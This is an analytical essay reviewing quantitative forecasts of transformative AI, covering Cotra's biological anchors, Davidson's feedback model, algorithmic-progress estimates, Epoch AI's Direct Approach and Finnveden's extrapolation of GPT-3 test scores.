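In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040 and put its probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons concerned the threshold for counting AI as transformative.

In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon develop the remaining capabilities. For example, if people would need ten years to get from some starting point to an AI scientist, automated researchers that sped up the work tenfold would cut that to one year.

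This lower bar also weakened her case for a long effective horizon. She had expected training to require long tasks mainly because she thought a model would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. Two years later she had seen little evidence that developers could train this ability with little compute, but she no longer thought the first transformative models needed it. AI research consists largely of coding and experiments, where a model can use skills close to those it practised in training and can often find out quickly whether a change worked. Progress on some benchmarks had also been faster than forecasters predicted.

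Other considerations pushed Cotra's date back, including regulation, the size of the investments required, the slow commercial use of language models and the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. Her formula gives the brain-based model about two data points per parameter. If the brain fixes the size of the model, raising this to the twenty implied by the scaling law requires ten times as much data and compute, which adds two and a half years at the rates she assumes. If a smaller model with more data can do the same job, as Hobbhahn argued, the scaling law supports a lower compute requirement. The disagreement is about whether the brain's size reflects the difficulty of its tasks or a shortage of experience to learn from.

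Cotra's new reasoning depends on how much human labour limits AI research. If researchers mostly wait for computers to finish their experiments, automating the researchers helps less. She has since come to think that automating them greatly accelerates AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), she interpreted a METR investigation of Anthropic as evidence that this acceleration had already begun there.

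### The growth of effective compute

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's framework to include this feedback. His model tracks the share of tasks that AI can perform as effective compute grows. Partial automation attracts investment and speeds up research, which raises effective compute. A central input is how much more effective compute a system needs to do all tasks than to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, adding the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

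John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model in 2025, using Epoch AI's measurements of what had happened since the forecasts. In the version Alexander presents, companies' physical training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year, through higher spending, cheaper chips and longer training runs. Algorithms had become three times as efficient each year, so effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year. Cotra and Davidson had been roughly right about spending and the price of chips. But they had not allowed for longer runs, and had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year.

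Alexander gives the total growth they expected as 3.6-fold a year. This is also his figure for the measured growth of physical compute alone, and Cotra's long-run rates come to only about 2.5, so it may be a slip. The conclusion is the same with either number. Ten orders of magnitude, slightly less than the distance from GPT-3 to Cotra's medium-horizon median, take

- 25 years at 2.5-fold a year
- 18 years at 3.6-fold
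- 9.7 years at 10.7-fold.

In Crox's recalculation, full automation of the economy arrives around 2030. Crox entered Epoch AI's growth rates and also lowered the threshold, though Alexander attributes the result to the growth rates. The rates alone moved the model's date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then estimated that the best systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, a system that can do everything needs about six orders of magnitude more compute than one that can do 1%, so the new starting point lowered the requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. To allow for slower growth, Crox considered fast, central and slow scenarios, whose dates averaged 2030.

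The growth rates are more trustworthy than the 2.5% because Epoch AI measured them. The 2.5% is an informed guess, and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. If the figure were 10%, the gap to full automation were narrower and there were no slowdown, AI would have been able to do every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

### How the ceilings delayed Cotra's date

At Cotra's rates, spending reaches its ceiling of 1% of American GDP in the early 2040s and can then grow only as fast as the economy. In the medium-horizon anchor, better algorithms can reduce the compute requirement by at most a factor of a thousand, a limit they reach around 2040 if they halve the requirement every two years. After both limits apply, effective compute grows only through cheaper hardware and economic growth, which together raise it by about a third each year. A tenfold increase then takes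 seven or eight years instead of two and a half. This slowdown comes just as developers approach the middle of her range of requirements, and it delays their reaching all the higher ones.

Alexander argued that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast close to current ones. As a rough check, her own inputs imply that a billion-dollar run in 2025 would perform about 4 × 10^26 actual operations. With algorithms improving threefold a year since 2020, that run would be equivalent to 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If her growth rates for hardware and spending are unchanged, a developer would reach the medium-horizon median in 2032 instead of 2043.

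But this works only without the ceiling on algorithmic progress. With the ceiling, algorithms improving threefold a year reach the thousandfold limit in 2026, and hardware and spending still don't supply the remaining compute until 2043, as before. So Cotra's forecast depended on how much improvement she thought was possible as well as how fast she expected it. Data on recent growth can show that she underestimated the pace, but they are weaker evidence about the limit because nobody has measured algorithmic progress on a transformative task.

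### Why image classifiers understated algorithmic progress

Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months, or a 1.7-fold improvement a year, comes from only six image-recognition models. The newest, EfficientNet-B0 from 2019, matched AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute. The same study reported a halving time of 13 months for software that solves a standard set of optimisation problems. A colleague read a 2013 survey by Katja Grace, which covered six areas of computing, as suggesting a halving time of between 13 and 36 months.

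Cotra lengthened these halving times to between two and three and a half years, partly because a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and the control of movement. Her estimate amounts to an improvement of 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year. This adjustment accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the difference, in orders of magnitude, between her estimate and the later figure of threefold a year, and most of the error was already in the image-recognition data.

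AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019. Alexander cites later research in which the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varied by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers had already found most of the improvements, and hard ones. The measured gain also depends on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts models. The design might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Someone who tested it only by matching an old, small model would record a gain of 10%, while a leading developer would get 300%.

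Algorithmic progress therefore has no single correct rate. Epoch AI estimates that better data and training techniques together cut the cost of developing a model of given ability threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated about sixfold a year. These figures correspond to halving times of about eight and five months, so even Hobbhahn's aggressive assumption of 1 to 1.3 years was too slow.

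Extrapolating the higher rates is also risky because part of the measured gain comes from methods that help only because training runs have grown. The gain would shrink if runs stopped growing. Davidson thinks the distortion is small for companies that measure their progress every few months, since the size of their runs changes little in that time. It could be much larger in a comparison between 2020 and 2026.

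### Frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who also led the 2020 work on scaling laws, thinks algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that he also thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one training run.

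backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure of less than 10²⁶ FLOPs for most of this year's Claude models includes reinforcement learning. But Vladimir Nesov replies there that the claim would still be true if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more. Anthropic may also be unusual, since its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

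A run of 10^26 FLOP is about 300 times as large as GPT-3's but smaller than the billion-dollar run that Cotra expected for 2025, so her forecast of physical compute was not too low for these models. Someone who followed only the size of training runs would have found little reason to move her date earlier and would have missed most of the improvement.

The same run is much larger when measured in effective compute. The table converts it to 2020 terms, assuming that each rate of algorithmic progress has held for six years. It also gives the year in which a developer would reach Cotra's medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. These projections start from the end of 2026 and ignore her ceilings.

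| Algorithmic progress per year | 10^26 FLOP in 2020 terms | Date if runs grow 3.6-fold a year | Date if runs stay at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (Cotra's rate for this anchor) | 8 × 10^26 | 2037 | 2077 |
| 3-fold (Epoch AI) | 7 × 10^28 | 2032 | 2038 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 5 × 10^30 | 2029 | 2031 |

Keeping training runs at their present size delays the date by forty years if algorithms improve at Cotra's rate, but by two if they improve sixfold a year. Centring a forecast on the size of the largest run was reasonable in 2020, when she expected algorithms to improve slowly, but that size is now much less informative. The dates in the table also depend on the rates continuing, which the record of the past six years does not guarantee.

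The disclosure may mean that outside estimates of algorithmic progress are too low. Researchers often infer this progress by comparing models' capabilities with their training compute. If they overestimated the compute behind recent Claude models, they attributed gains from better methods to compute. The size of the error depends on how many of the models in their data came from Anthropic and how far off the compute figures were.

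Physical compute still matters. Kaplan called it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. Better algorithms therefore depend partly on compute that is not counted in the final run. Cotra's model treats algorithmic progress and the compute of the largest run as separate inputs, and so does the last column of the table. A company could keep its runs at 10^26 FLOP and continue to improve quickly while its total supply of computers grew. If that supply stopped growing, algorithmic progress would probably slow, and the dates in the last column would be too early.

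## The argument from training loss

Cotra based her estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI on the brain. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed basing it on the scaling law for language models instead. They asked how low a model's loss must fall before an expert can no longer tell a long stretch of its writing from human work, then used the law to find how much compute that loss requires. Epoch AI, where both worked, calls this the Direct Approach and used it to build a forecast with a median of 2029.

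It is hard to choose the threshold loss. Under the scaling law, a model would need infinite compute to reach the entropy of text, so perfect imitation of human writing can't be the threshold. Human loss at next-word prediction is also unsuitable, because fairly small models already do better. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* found this on web text, both in how often the top guess was right and in perplexity. A useful threshold, if there is one, lies slightly above the entropy, and the Direct Approach is a way to work out how far above.

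### Imitation as a test of competence

The argument starts from a premise close to Alan Turing's imitation game. If a skilled judge cannot reliably tell a model's long outputs from those of human experts, the model is at least as competent at the task as the experts, because any lapse would help the judge tell them apart. For example, a model that writes large new code bases that read, compile and run like those on GitHub must in some functional sense have learned to program.

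A system can be competent without being able to imitate people. A Go program, for example, can play far better than people while making moves that no person would make. Developers may therefore find ways to reach competence with less compute than imitation requires, so the compute needed for imitation is an upper bound on the compute needed for competence.

Barnett and Besiroglu measure imitation by a model's k-performance, the average number of samples a judge needs to tell the model reliably from a human expert. For example, a chess program might have a k-performance of 250 moves when a grandmaster is the judge. Most games end well before that, so the grandmaster would rarely catch the program within one game, and it probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. For a language model, the samples are tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu were considering scientific research as the task, and Epoch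 AI chose its values of k with the length of a scientific paper in mind, which averages about 5,600 tokens.

### From loss to k-performance

Suppose an ideal judge has to decide whether a person or the model wrote a text. The judge reads one token at a time and knows exactly how likely each next token is in human writing and in the model's. If "six" follows "The train leaves at" a quarter of the time in human writing and a fifth of the time in the model's, a person is 1.25 times as likely as the model to write "six" there. When the judge reads "six", the judge therefore multiplies the odds of a human author by 1.25, which adds ln 1.25, or 0.22, to their logarithm.

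Some tokens are evidence that the model wrote the text, and others are evidence that a person did. On human text, the average net evidence an ideal judge gains per token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals the reducible loss.

To be 90% confident, a judge who starts from even odds must reach odds of nine to one, which means moving the logarithm of the odds by ln 9, or 2.20. A judge who stops there is right nine times in ten, so the average movement towards the truth is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76. Dividing this by the evidence per token gives the number of tokens. Human judges are not ideal, and Barnett and Besiroglu assume that they learn more slowly by a constant factor, the slowdown:

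k ≈ 1.76 × slowdown / reducible loss

A slowdown of 50 may instead mean that the judge notices only one fiftieth of the evidence and weighs that part correctly, which leads to the same formula.

*Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) had already shown that the best possible detector's error rate falls exponentially with the number of tokens multiplied by the reducible loss. Barnett and Besiroglu added the human judge and the scaling law, which together turn a length of text into an amount of compute.

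The derivation simplifies in two places. The training loss is an average over human text, so it determines how fast evidence builds up when a person wrote the passage, but not the different rate when the model wrote it. The formula also treats language as a stationary ergodic process, meaning that its statistics do not drift and that a long enough sample reveals them all. Real language does not quite fit this assumption, because a word can depend on text arbitrarily far back.

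### Chinchilla as an example

With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, Chinchilla's model-size term, A/N^α, is 0.083 and its training-data term, B/D^β, is 0.163, so its reducible loss is 0.247. An ideal judge needs 1.76/0.247, or about 7 tokens, to recognise its writing with 90% confidence. A judge 50 times slower needs 356 tokens, or about two paragraphs.

For the same judge to need 10,000 tokens, the reducible loss must fall to 50 × 1.76/10,000 = 0.0088, one twenty-eighth of Chinchilla's. The cheapest way to get there divides the compute so that αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, the point at which a little more compute does as much good spent on parameters as on text. The result is 5.4 × 10^14 parameters and 4.1 × 10^17 tokens:

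6 × (5.4 × 10^14) × (4.1 × 10^17) ≈ 1.3 × 10^33 FLOP

The corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give a much lower figure.

| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's reducible loss | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Tokens an ideal judge needs | 7 | 11 |
| Tokens a judge 50 times slower needs | 356 | 561 |
| Parameters for k = 10,000 | 5.4 × 10^14 | 2.9 × 10^14 |
| Training tokens for k = 10,000 | 4.1 × 10^17 | 3.5 × 10^15 |
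| Compute for k = 10,000 (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10^33 | 6 × 10^30 |

The two versions of the law differ by less than 2% in their estimates of Chinchilla's total loss, but by a factor of 200 in their estimates of the compute for 10,000 tokens.

The compute requirement is also very sensitive to k. On logarithmic axes, k-performance plotted against compute is close to a straight line with a shallow slope. Making k ten times as long takes 6.5 more orders of magnitude of compute with the published constants and 5.6 with the corrected ones. Only the ratio of k to the slowdown enters the formula, so making the slowdown ten times as large lowers the requirement by the same amount.

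The theorem in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) makes the assumption about stationary language less worrying because it holds for any two distributions of text. It limits how well any judge can tell the two apart after reading a given number of tokens that follow a human-written opening. To be right 90% of the time, a judge needs at least 1.28 tokens divided by the reducible loss, which is 5 tokens for Chinchilla with the published constants. The formula gives a similar number, 7, and both numbers grow in the same way as the loss falls.

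### The guesses for k and the slowdown

Nobody had measured either input, so Barnett and Besiroglu asked Epoch AI's staff for estimates and averaged them. The median for k was about 21,000 tokens, with a 15th percentile of about 3,100 and an 85th of about 142,000. The median for the slowdown was 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th of about 290.

The scaling law turns these modest-looking ranges into a very wide range for the required compute. If the two guesses are independent, an 80% interval is about 18 orders of magnitude wide with the published constants and 15 with the corrected ones. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Cotra's model for a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude, and theirs is not much narrower. Its advantage is that experiments could narrow it. They proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown. They also suggested finding a sensible k by applying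 the method to tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, where researchers can compare the predicted compute with the amount that programs needed.

Barnett reached his own, narrower range by considering the length of text over which Chinchilla could reason coherently. Someone who thinks it can manage a tweet but not a short blog post, for example, should put the slowdown at 10 or more but below 50, and can then use the law to extrapolate to the length of a scientific paper. This reasoning led him to a central range of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and a firm upper limit of about 10^40. The method is easier than running an experiment, but it relies on one person's impression of how well the model reasons instead of the judge's ability to detect a model.

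### The dates from Epoch AI's interactive model

Epoch AI converted the compute requirement into a forecast of dates by combining it with projections of algorithmic progress, spending and hardware. In each of many simulated futures, transformative AI arrives in the year when effective compute first exceeds the requirement. The published result is a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The 10th percentile is 2025, the median 2029 and the 90th percentile 2084.

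The model, like Cotra's, also lowers the probability of low requirements, here those near or below 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time. Because imitation gives only an upper bound, the model then moves every requirement two sevenths of the way towards 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, so a requirement of 10^35 FLOP becomes about 10^32. The exact fraction is Epoch AI's judgement, based on its view that the bound was unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if models that predict the next token remained the dominant approach.

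Epoch AI presented the output as an illustration of what extrapolating trends predicts, not as its researchers' overall view. Barnett's own median in 2023 was 20 to 30 years away, after he allowed for regulation, other delays and the chance that the model was wrong.

The median has changed with the inputs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which compares the inputs with those of other forecasters, recorded it as 2036. *Now THIS is forecasting*, an explanation of the method by the AI scenario research group Convergence Analysis, gives 2033. One reason for the earlier dates is that Epoch AI raised its growth rates for spending and algorithms in October 2023.

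### How much of the earlier date comes from the threshold

With the median guesses for k and the slowdown, the published constants give a requirement of about 10^35 FLOP. Cotra's distribution also reaches 50% at about 10^35 FLOP, but her figure assumes 2020 algorithms, while the Direct Approach figure assumes 2022 algorithms. With 2020 algorithms, the Direct Approach requirement would be somewhat higher than hers. Before Epoch AI's adjustments, the scaling law therefore gives no reason to expect transformative AI sooner than the biological anchors predict.

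Convergence Analysis reran an older version of the calculation in a Python notebook, which makes somewhat different assumptions from the interactive model. With the published constants, the notebook gave a median requirement of 10^36 FLOP and a median date of 2054, two years later than Cotra's.

Lowering the requirement from 10^35 to 10^32 brings the date forward by about seven years at the pace Cotra expected before her ceilings took effect. But this part of the difference comes from Epoch AI's judgement about how loose the bound is, and someone could make the same adjustment to Cotra's anchors.

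Hadshar's comparison shows how the growth rates affect the result. It keeps the threshold and most other inputs but replaces the rates of spending growth and algorithmic progress with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022 with 169 participants. About half were experts and half were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

| | Epoch AI | Experts | Superforecasters |
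|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending per year | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude per year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.09–0.20 |
| Median date | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |

With the experts' growth rates, the Direct Approach gives the same median as Cotra's model. Faster growth, especially in spending, can therefore account for the whole 16-year difference between 2036 and 2052. The contributions are not additive, because a lower threshold brings the date forward by fewer years when compute is growing quickly. Still, growth accounts for most of the difference, and the adjustment to the bound accounts for most of the rest.

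Epoch AI's growth estimates were closer to the truth. The forecasters finished in October 2022, and since then training compute has grown and algorithms have improved much faster than they expected. The forecasters' growth rates also don't explain their timelines. When the organisers asked directly about transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, the superforecasters gave 3.75% and the experts 16%. With their inputs, the model gives 53% and 65%. So they doubted either that this much compute would produce such an AI model or that it would transform the economy so quickly.

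### Whether a human judge is a slow ideal judge

The premise and the numbers are based on different kinds of judge. Indistinguishability shows competence only if the judge would notice incompetence, so Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge unlimited time and any tools. But a slowdown of 50 describes a judge who takes in 2% of the evidence, learning as much from 10,000 tokens as an ideal judge would from 200. A model could make serious mistakes in the parts the judge misses and still pass.

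As a result, poor judges make the forecast date earlier, even if the AI is the same. When Convergence Analysis assumed that judges were only two to five times slower than ideal, the median date moved from 2033 to 2076. Multiplying k by ten, as if the model had to fool the judge for ten papers instead of one, moved the median date to 2057.

In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Nuño Sempere liked the overall approach but doubted that a constant slowdown describes people well. He argued that judges who knew they were too cautious could correct for it and update faster. He thought it more likely that people also make errors, taking some evidence for a human author as evidence for a model. He also noted that a model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make a mistake that clearly identifies the text as a model's, as image generators did with hands. Strong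 evidence would then be rare, and the average would poorly predict how long a judge needs.

The closest existing experiment predates the Direct Approach. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people could tell excerpts from web pages apart from text generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Each person saw 16 tokens, guessed whether a human had written them, then saw twice as many and guessed again, up to 192 tokens. At the full length, untrained online workers were right about half the time. University students who had first reviewed ten examples as a group reached 71.4%, and the best of them reached 85% or more.

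The formula gives an infinite slowdown for a judge who never does better than chance, so GPT-2 would have unlimited k-performance with the online workers as judges. But GPT-2 was plainly less competent than the people who wrote the web pages. A model's k-performance is therefore weak evidence of its competence unless the judge is good.

A crude calculation puts the students' slowdown within the range that Epoch AI's staff guessed. By the corrected scaling law, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 used in the experiment has a reducible loss of at least 0.39, so an ideal judge should reach 71% confidence within a token or two. The students were at least about a hundred times slower. But Ippolito and colleagues also found strong evidence that the slowdown is not constant. They generated some of the text by restricting GPT-2 to its 40 most likely tokens at each step. People found this text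 the hardest to recognise, with 64% accuracy, while an automatic detector found it the easiest, with 88%. When GPT-2 could use any token, people's accuracy rose to 71% and the detector's fell to 79%. People noticed errors of meaning, while the detector picked up statistical oddities that people missed.

Barnett and Besiroglu designed an experiment to measure the slowdown and test whether it is constant. Volunteers press a key to reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. They earn rewards for speed and for being right about as often as they claim, and they practise until they are good at it. The researchers then compare the number of words the volunteers needed with the number an ideal judge would need. Nobody seems to have published results from such an experiment. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) used the same framework in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the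 Earth* to study how hard it is to tell a large model from a small one, and still had to leave the slowdown as a free parameter.

In a newer study, *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people and found that participants could not reliably tell the work of six language models from human writing. The Direct Approach predicts this result for short texts and ordinary readers. The result can't be used to estimate the slowdown, because that requires knowing how much text the same people would need to tell the difference.

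### Extrapolating the scaling law

Under the corrected constants, a k of 10,000 requires seven orders of magnitude more compute than Chinchilla used, or nine under the published ones. Chinchilla was already larger than any of the runs used for the fit. Sempere noted that the formula is flexible, because it has four constants plus a floor that researchers can estimate only jointly with them. He expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether the law continues to hold, but thought a forecast that assumes it does was still worth having.

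Some independent work supports the law within its range. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues traced the law's disagreement with the earlier law of Kaplan and colleagues to three differences in method. After correcting for these, they got results on two other collections of web text that agreed closely with those of Hoffmann and colleagues. This agreement covers the best model size for a given amount of compute, but not what the loss will be with a million times more compute.

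Small changes to the fit have large effects at that distance. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the poor fit of the published constants to rounding as well as to the program that stopped too early. The printed exponent for data was 0.28, while the source file of the paper had 0.2849. Rounding alone nearly doubles the compute in the Chinchilla example, and the early stop accounts for most of the rest of the 200-fold difference. (Epoch AI's page for the interactive model also prints A as 306 instead of 406, which by itself would cut the requirement by more than half.)

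In the notebook, the corrected constants moved the median date from 2054 to 2044 and the median requirement from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP. The probability of transformative AI by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%. The correction may not be final. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs that used very little text for their model size and had unusually high losses. With those runs included, the constants listed by Convergence Analysis reduce the compute in the example again, to roughly 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The blog The Shape of Code has also reported errors in how Besiroglu and colleagues extracted the data from the chart. One set of training runs from 2022 therefore supports figures from 3 × 10^29 to 10^33 FLOP, depending on how researchers process the data.

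It would also be hard to tell when a model had reached the threshold. The standard error of E, the entropy term, is 0.03 in the corrected fit, more than three times the reducible loss of 0.0088 in the example. A developer could measure a model's total loss exactly and still not know whether it was close enough to E.

The amount of training text is another obstacle. Even with the corrected constants, the example requires about a hundred times the 36 trillion tokens that Qwen3-1.7B was trained on. With the published constants, it requires more than ten thousand times as many tokens as Qwen3-1.7B. If a developer filled the gap with model-generated text, the model would no longer be training on the human writing it is supposed to imitate.

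### An upper bound used as a forecast

Sempere described the method's output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound on the compute needed for transformative AI. The interactive model turns this forecast into a date, which readers can easily take as a prediction of when transformative AI will arrive.

There are good reasons to think that much less compute than the bound would be enough. Imitating people down to their choice of words is an inefficient way to learn science, because most of the effort goes into matching details that don't affect correctness. Reinforcement learning can directly reward a correct proof or a working program, whatever its style. Barnett agreed, and in 2023 he centred his estimate on 10^32 FLOP with that year's algorithms, several orders of magnitude below the unadjusted requirement. Developers have since begun to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the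 bound may be looser than Epoch AI's adjustment allowed.

AI progress up to late 2026 does not yet test the requirement. If algorithms have improved three- to sixfold a year since Hoffmann and colleagues published their law, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, about the most that Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models, is equivalent to between 2 × 10^28 and 5 × 10^29 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. The corrected example needs 12 to 330 times more compute than that. The argument is therefore consistent with both the absence of transformative AI so far and its arrival within a few years.

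### The work behind the text

A bound can also be too low, if a model could pass the test without being able to do the job. A scientific paper leaves out most of the failed experiments, discarded ideas and months of looking at data that led to it. Its length may therefore be a poor guide to the length of reasoning that a model has to sustain, and k should perhaps be much larger than 10,000. Each tenfold increase in k raises the computation required by 5.6 orders of magnitude, so the requirement would soon exceed Cotra's evolution anchor.

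Barnett answered that a model cannot reliably produce good papers without going through the steps that make them good. If the results are sound, and not the product of fraud or selective statistics, some process must have proposed the hypotheses and checked them. This is a fair answer as long as the judge can verify the results, which is easier in mathematics or software, where the text contains nearly everything needed to check the work, than in biology, where someone has to repeat the experiment.

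He also conceded that most science requires observing the world, and that a model might reason well over long texts without immediately transforming the economy. He regarded the step from good reasoning to transformative AI as a separate assumption, which he had not defended and found questionable. He acknowledged, too, that he had no scaling law for scientific writing. The constants come from general text, and a model's average loss on such text could keep falling because it learned more about celebrities and recipes, even if its grasp of science did not improve.

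Gundlach and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that a tiny improvement in average loss can hide an important ability, because a model learns common patterns early and rarer ones later. For example, few tokens on the web depend on arithmetic, but a model must learn the rules of arithmetic to predict those few well. The paper's conclusions rest on the loss on a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that these conclusions still apply once models learn from reinforcement or from data the models generate themselves, since such models can acquire skills that human text does not contain.

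## The argument from test scores plotted against loss

The Direct Approach relies on an imaginary judge to infer a model's ability from its loss. A simpler method is to plot models' test scores against their losses and extend the trend to lower losses. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, did this with OpenAI's published results for GPT-3. He wanted to know how much compute a larger model of the same kind would need to score close to the maximum, and whether such a model would be transformative.

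### Extending the GPT-3 results

OpenAI had trained eight models, of which GPT-3 was the largest, and given them all the same tests in 11 categories, including translation, reading comprehension, common sense and arithmetic. A model can get further by guessing on some tests than on others, so Finnveden rescaled the scores:

normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

On a four-option test with a maximum of 95%, for example, a score of 60% becomes (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 50%. Where the human score was known, he set the maximum about five points above it. He then averaged the categories with equal weight, because arithmetic had ten tests, more than twice the usual number, and would otherwise have dominated the average.

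He plotted the normalised scores against the logarithm of each model's loss on held-out text, and fitted both straight lines and S-curves running from 0 to 100%. He preferred the S-curves as a central guess, because he expected progress to slow near the maximum. But the trend looked quite straight, so he thought the S-curves were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

Plotting scores against the number of parameters would have been easier but misleading. All eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens, which by the standards of 2020 was far too much for the small ones and barely enough for GPT-3. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, so a trend based on size would have understated the benefit of making models larger. Loss reflects both size and the amount of training text, but using it requires assuming that a small model trained on a lot of text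 and a large model trained on little will get the same scores if their losses are equal.

Finnveden converted loss to compute using the 2020 scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, which contradict each other when extended far enough. One formula gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Another gives the loss for a given number of parameters and tokens if training continues until the model stops improving. Beyond about a trillion parameters, the compute in the first formula is not enough for even one pass through the text that the second requires. Finnveden therefore used the second formula and assumed a single pass, at six operations per parameter per token. A different set of constants from the same paper would have made his compute estimates two to five times as large.

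Near-perfect scores turned out to require at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, which would have cost about $1 billion in 2020. He thought it more likely than not that five to six orders of magnitude would be enough, which would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better software might reduce this to $10–100 billion, even allowing for a possible shortage of text, and five to ten years of improvements in hardware prices might reduce it further to $1–10 billion.

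### From test scores to a date

Finnveden thought that a model with near-perfect scores could easily be adapted to customer service, scheduling, routine programming and similar work, but he did not think it would automate most of the economy. The tests gave little evidence about whether a model could make long-term plans or have new scientific ideas.

Finnveden also used the curves to check Cotra's model, which assumes that short and long tasks require about the same number of parameters and differ only in how much compute training takes. If so, the size at which a model masters very short tasks is also an estimate of the size of a transformative model. The curves approached the maximum score near Cotra's median parameter count. Her 80% range ran from 3 × 10^11 parameters, about the size of GPT-3, to 10^18, so the two estimates could easily have been far apart. He took the match as some evidence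 that her median was about right.

The extrapolation alone therefore gives no reason to expect transformative AI earlier than Cotra did. Expecting it earlier requires also assuming that training on short tasks is enough. GPT-3 gets feedback after every token, or about every quarter of a second at human reading speed. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor uses 8.8 hours, about 130,000 times as long.

| | Compute required with 2020 methods (FLOP) |
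|---|---|
| Feedback after every token | 3 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Feedback after 8.8 hours | 4 × 10^33 to 4 × 10^34 |

The upper row shows Finnveden's figure of five to six orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3. The lower row is that figure multiplied by 130,000, and its upper end is close to Cotra's medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34. Effective compute would take about 13 years to grow from the upper row to the lower at the 2.5-fold annual rate Cotra expected, and five years at the 10.7-fold rate in Alexander's account. Finnveden was unsure whether horizon length was a coherent variable.

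Someone who drops the long horizon must also believe that near-perfect test scores would carry over to most paid work, which Finnveden doubted.

### PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

In April 2022 Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. Finnveden added PaLM to his graph without refitting the curves in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022). Google had not reported a comparable loss, so he inferred one from the model's size and training text.

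PaLM's average score was on the trend. PaLM did better than expected on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests, and worse on factual questions, completing passages and working out what pronouns refer to. Finnveden gave the average little weight because his weighting of the categories was arbitrary. He added that two years of better methods should have put PaLM above a trend based on 2020 models, so a score on the trend was arguably a little disappointing.

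By then Hoffmann and colleagues had published their scaling law. Finnveden explained in the comments that it moved his forecast and Cotra's in opposite directions. If the threshold is a test score, a better split between parameters and text reaches it with less compute, and the date moves closer. If the threshold is a brain-sized model, the date moves away, as in Cotra's 2022 revision. In his copy of Cotra's model, the median requirement of the neural-network anchors rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude. (This is more than the tenfold increase that follows from her formula, because his copy had started with much less data per parameter.)

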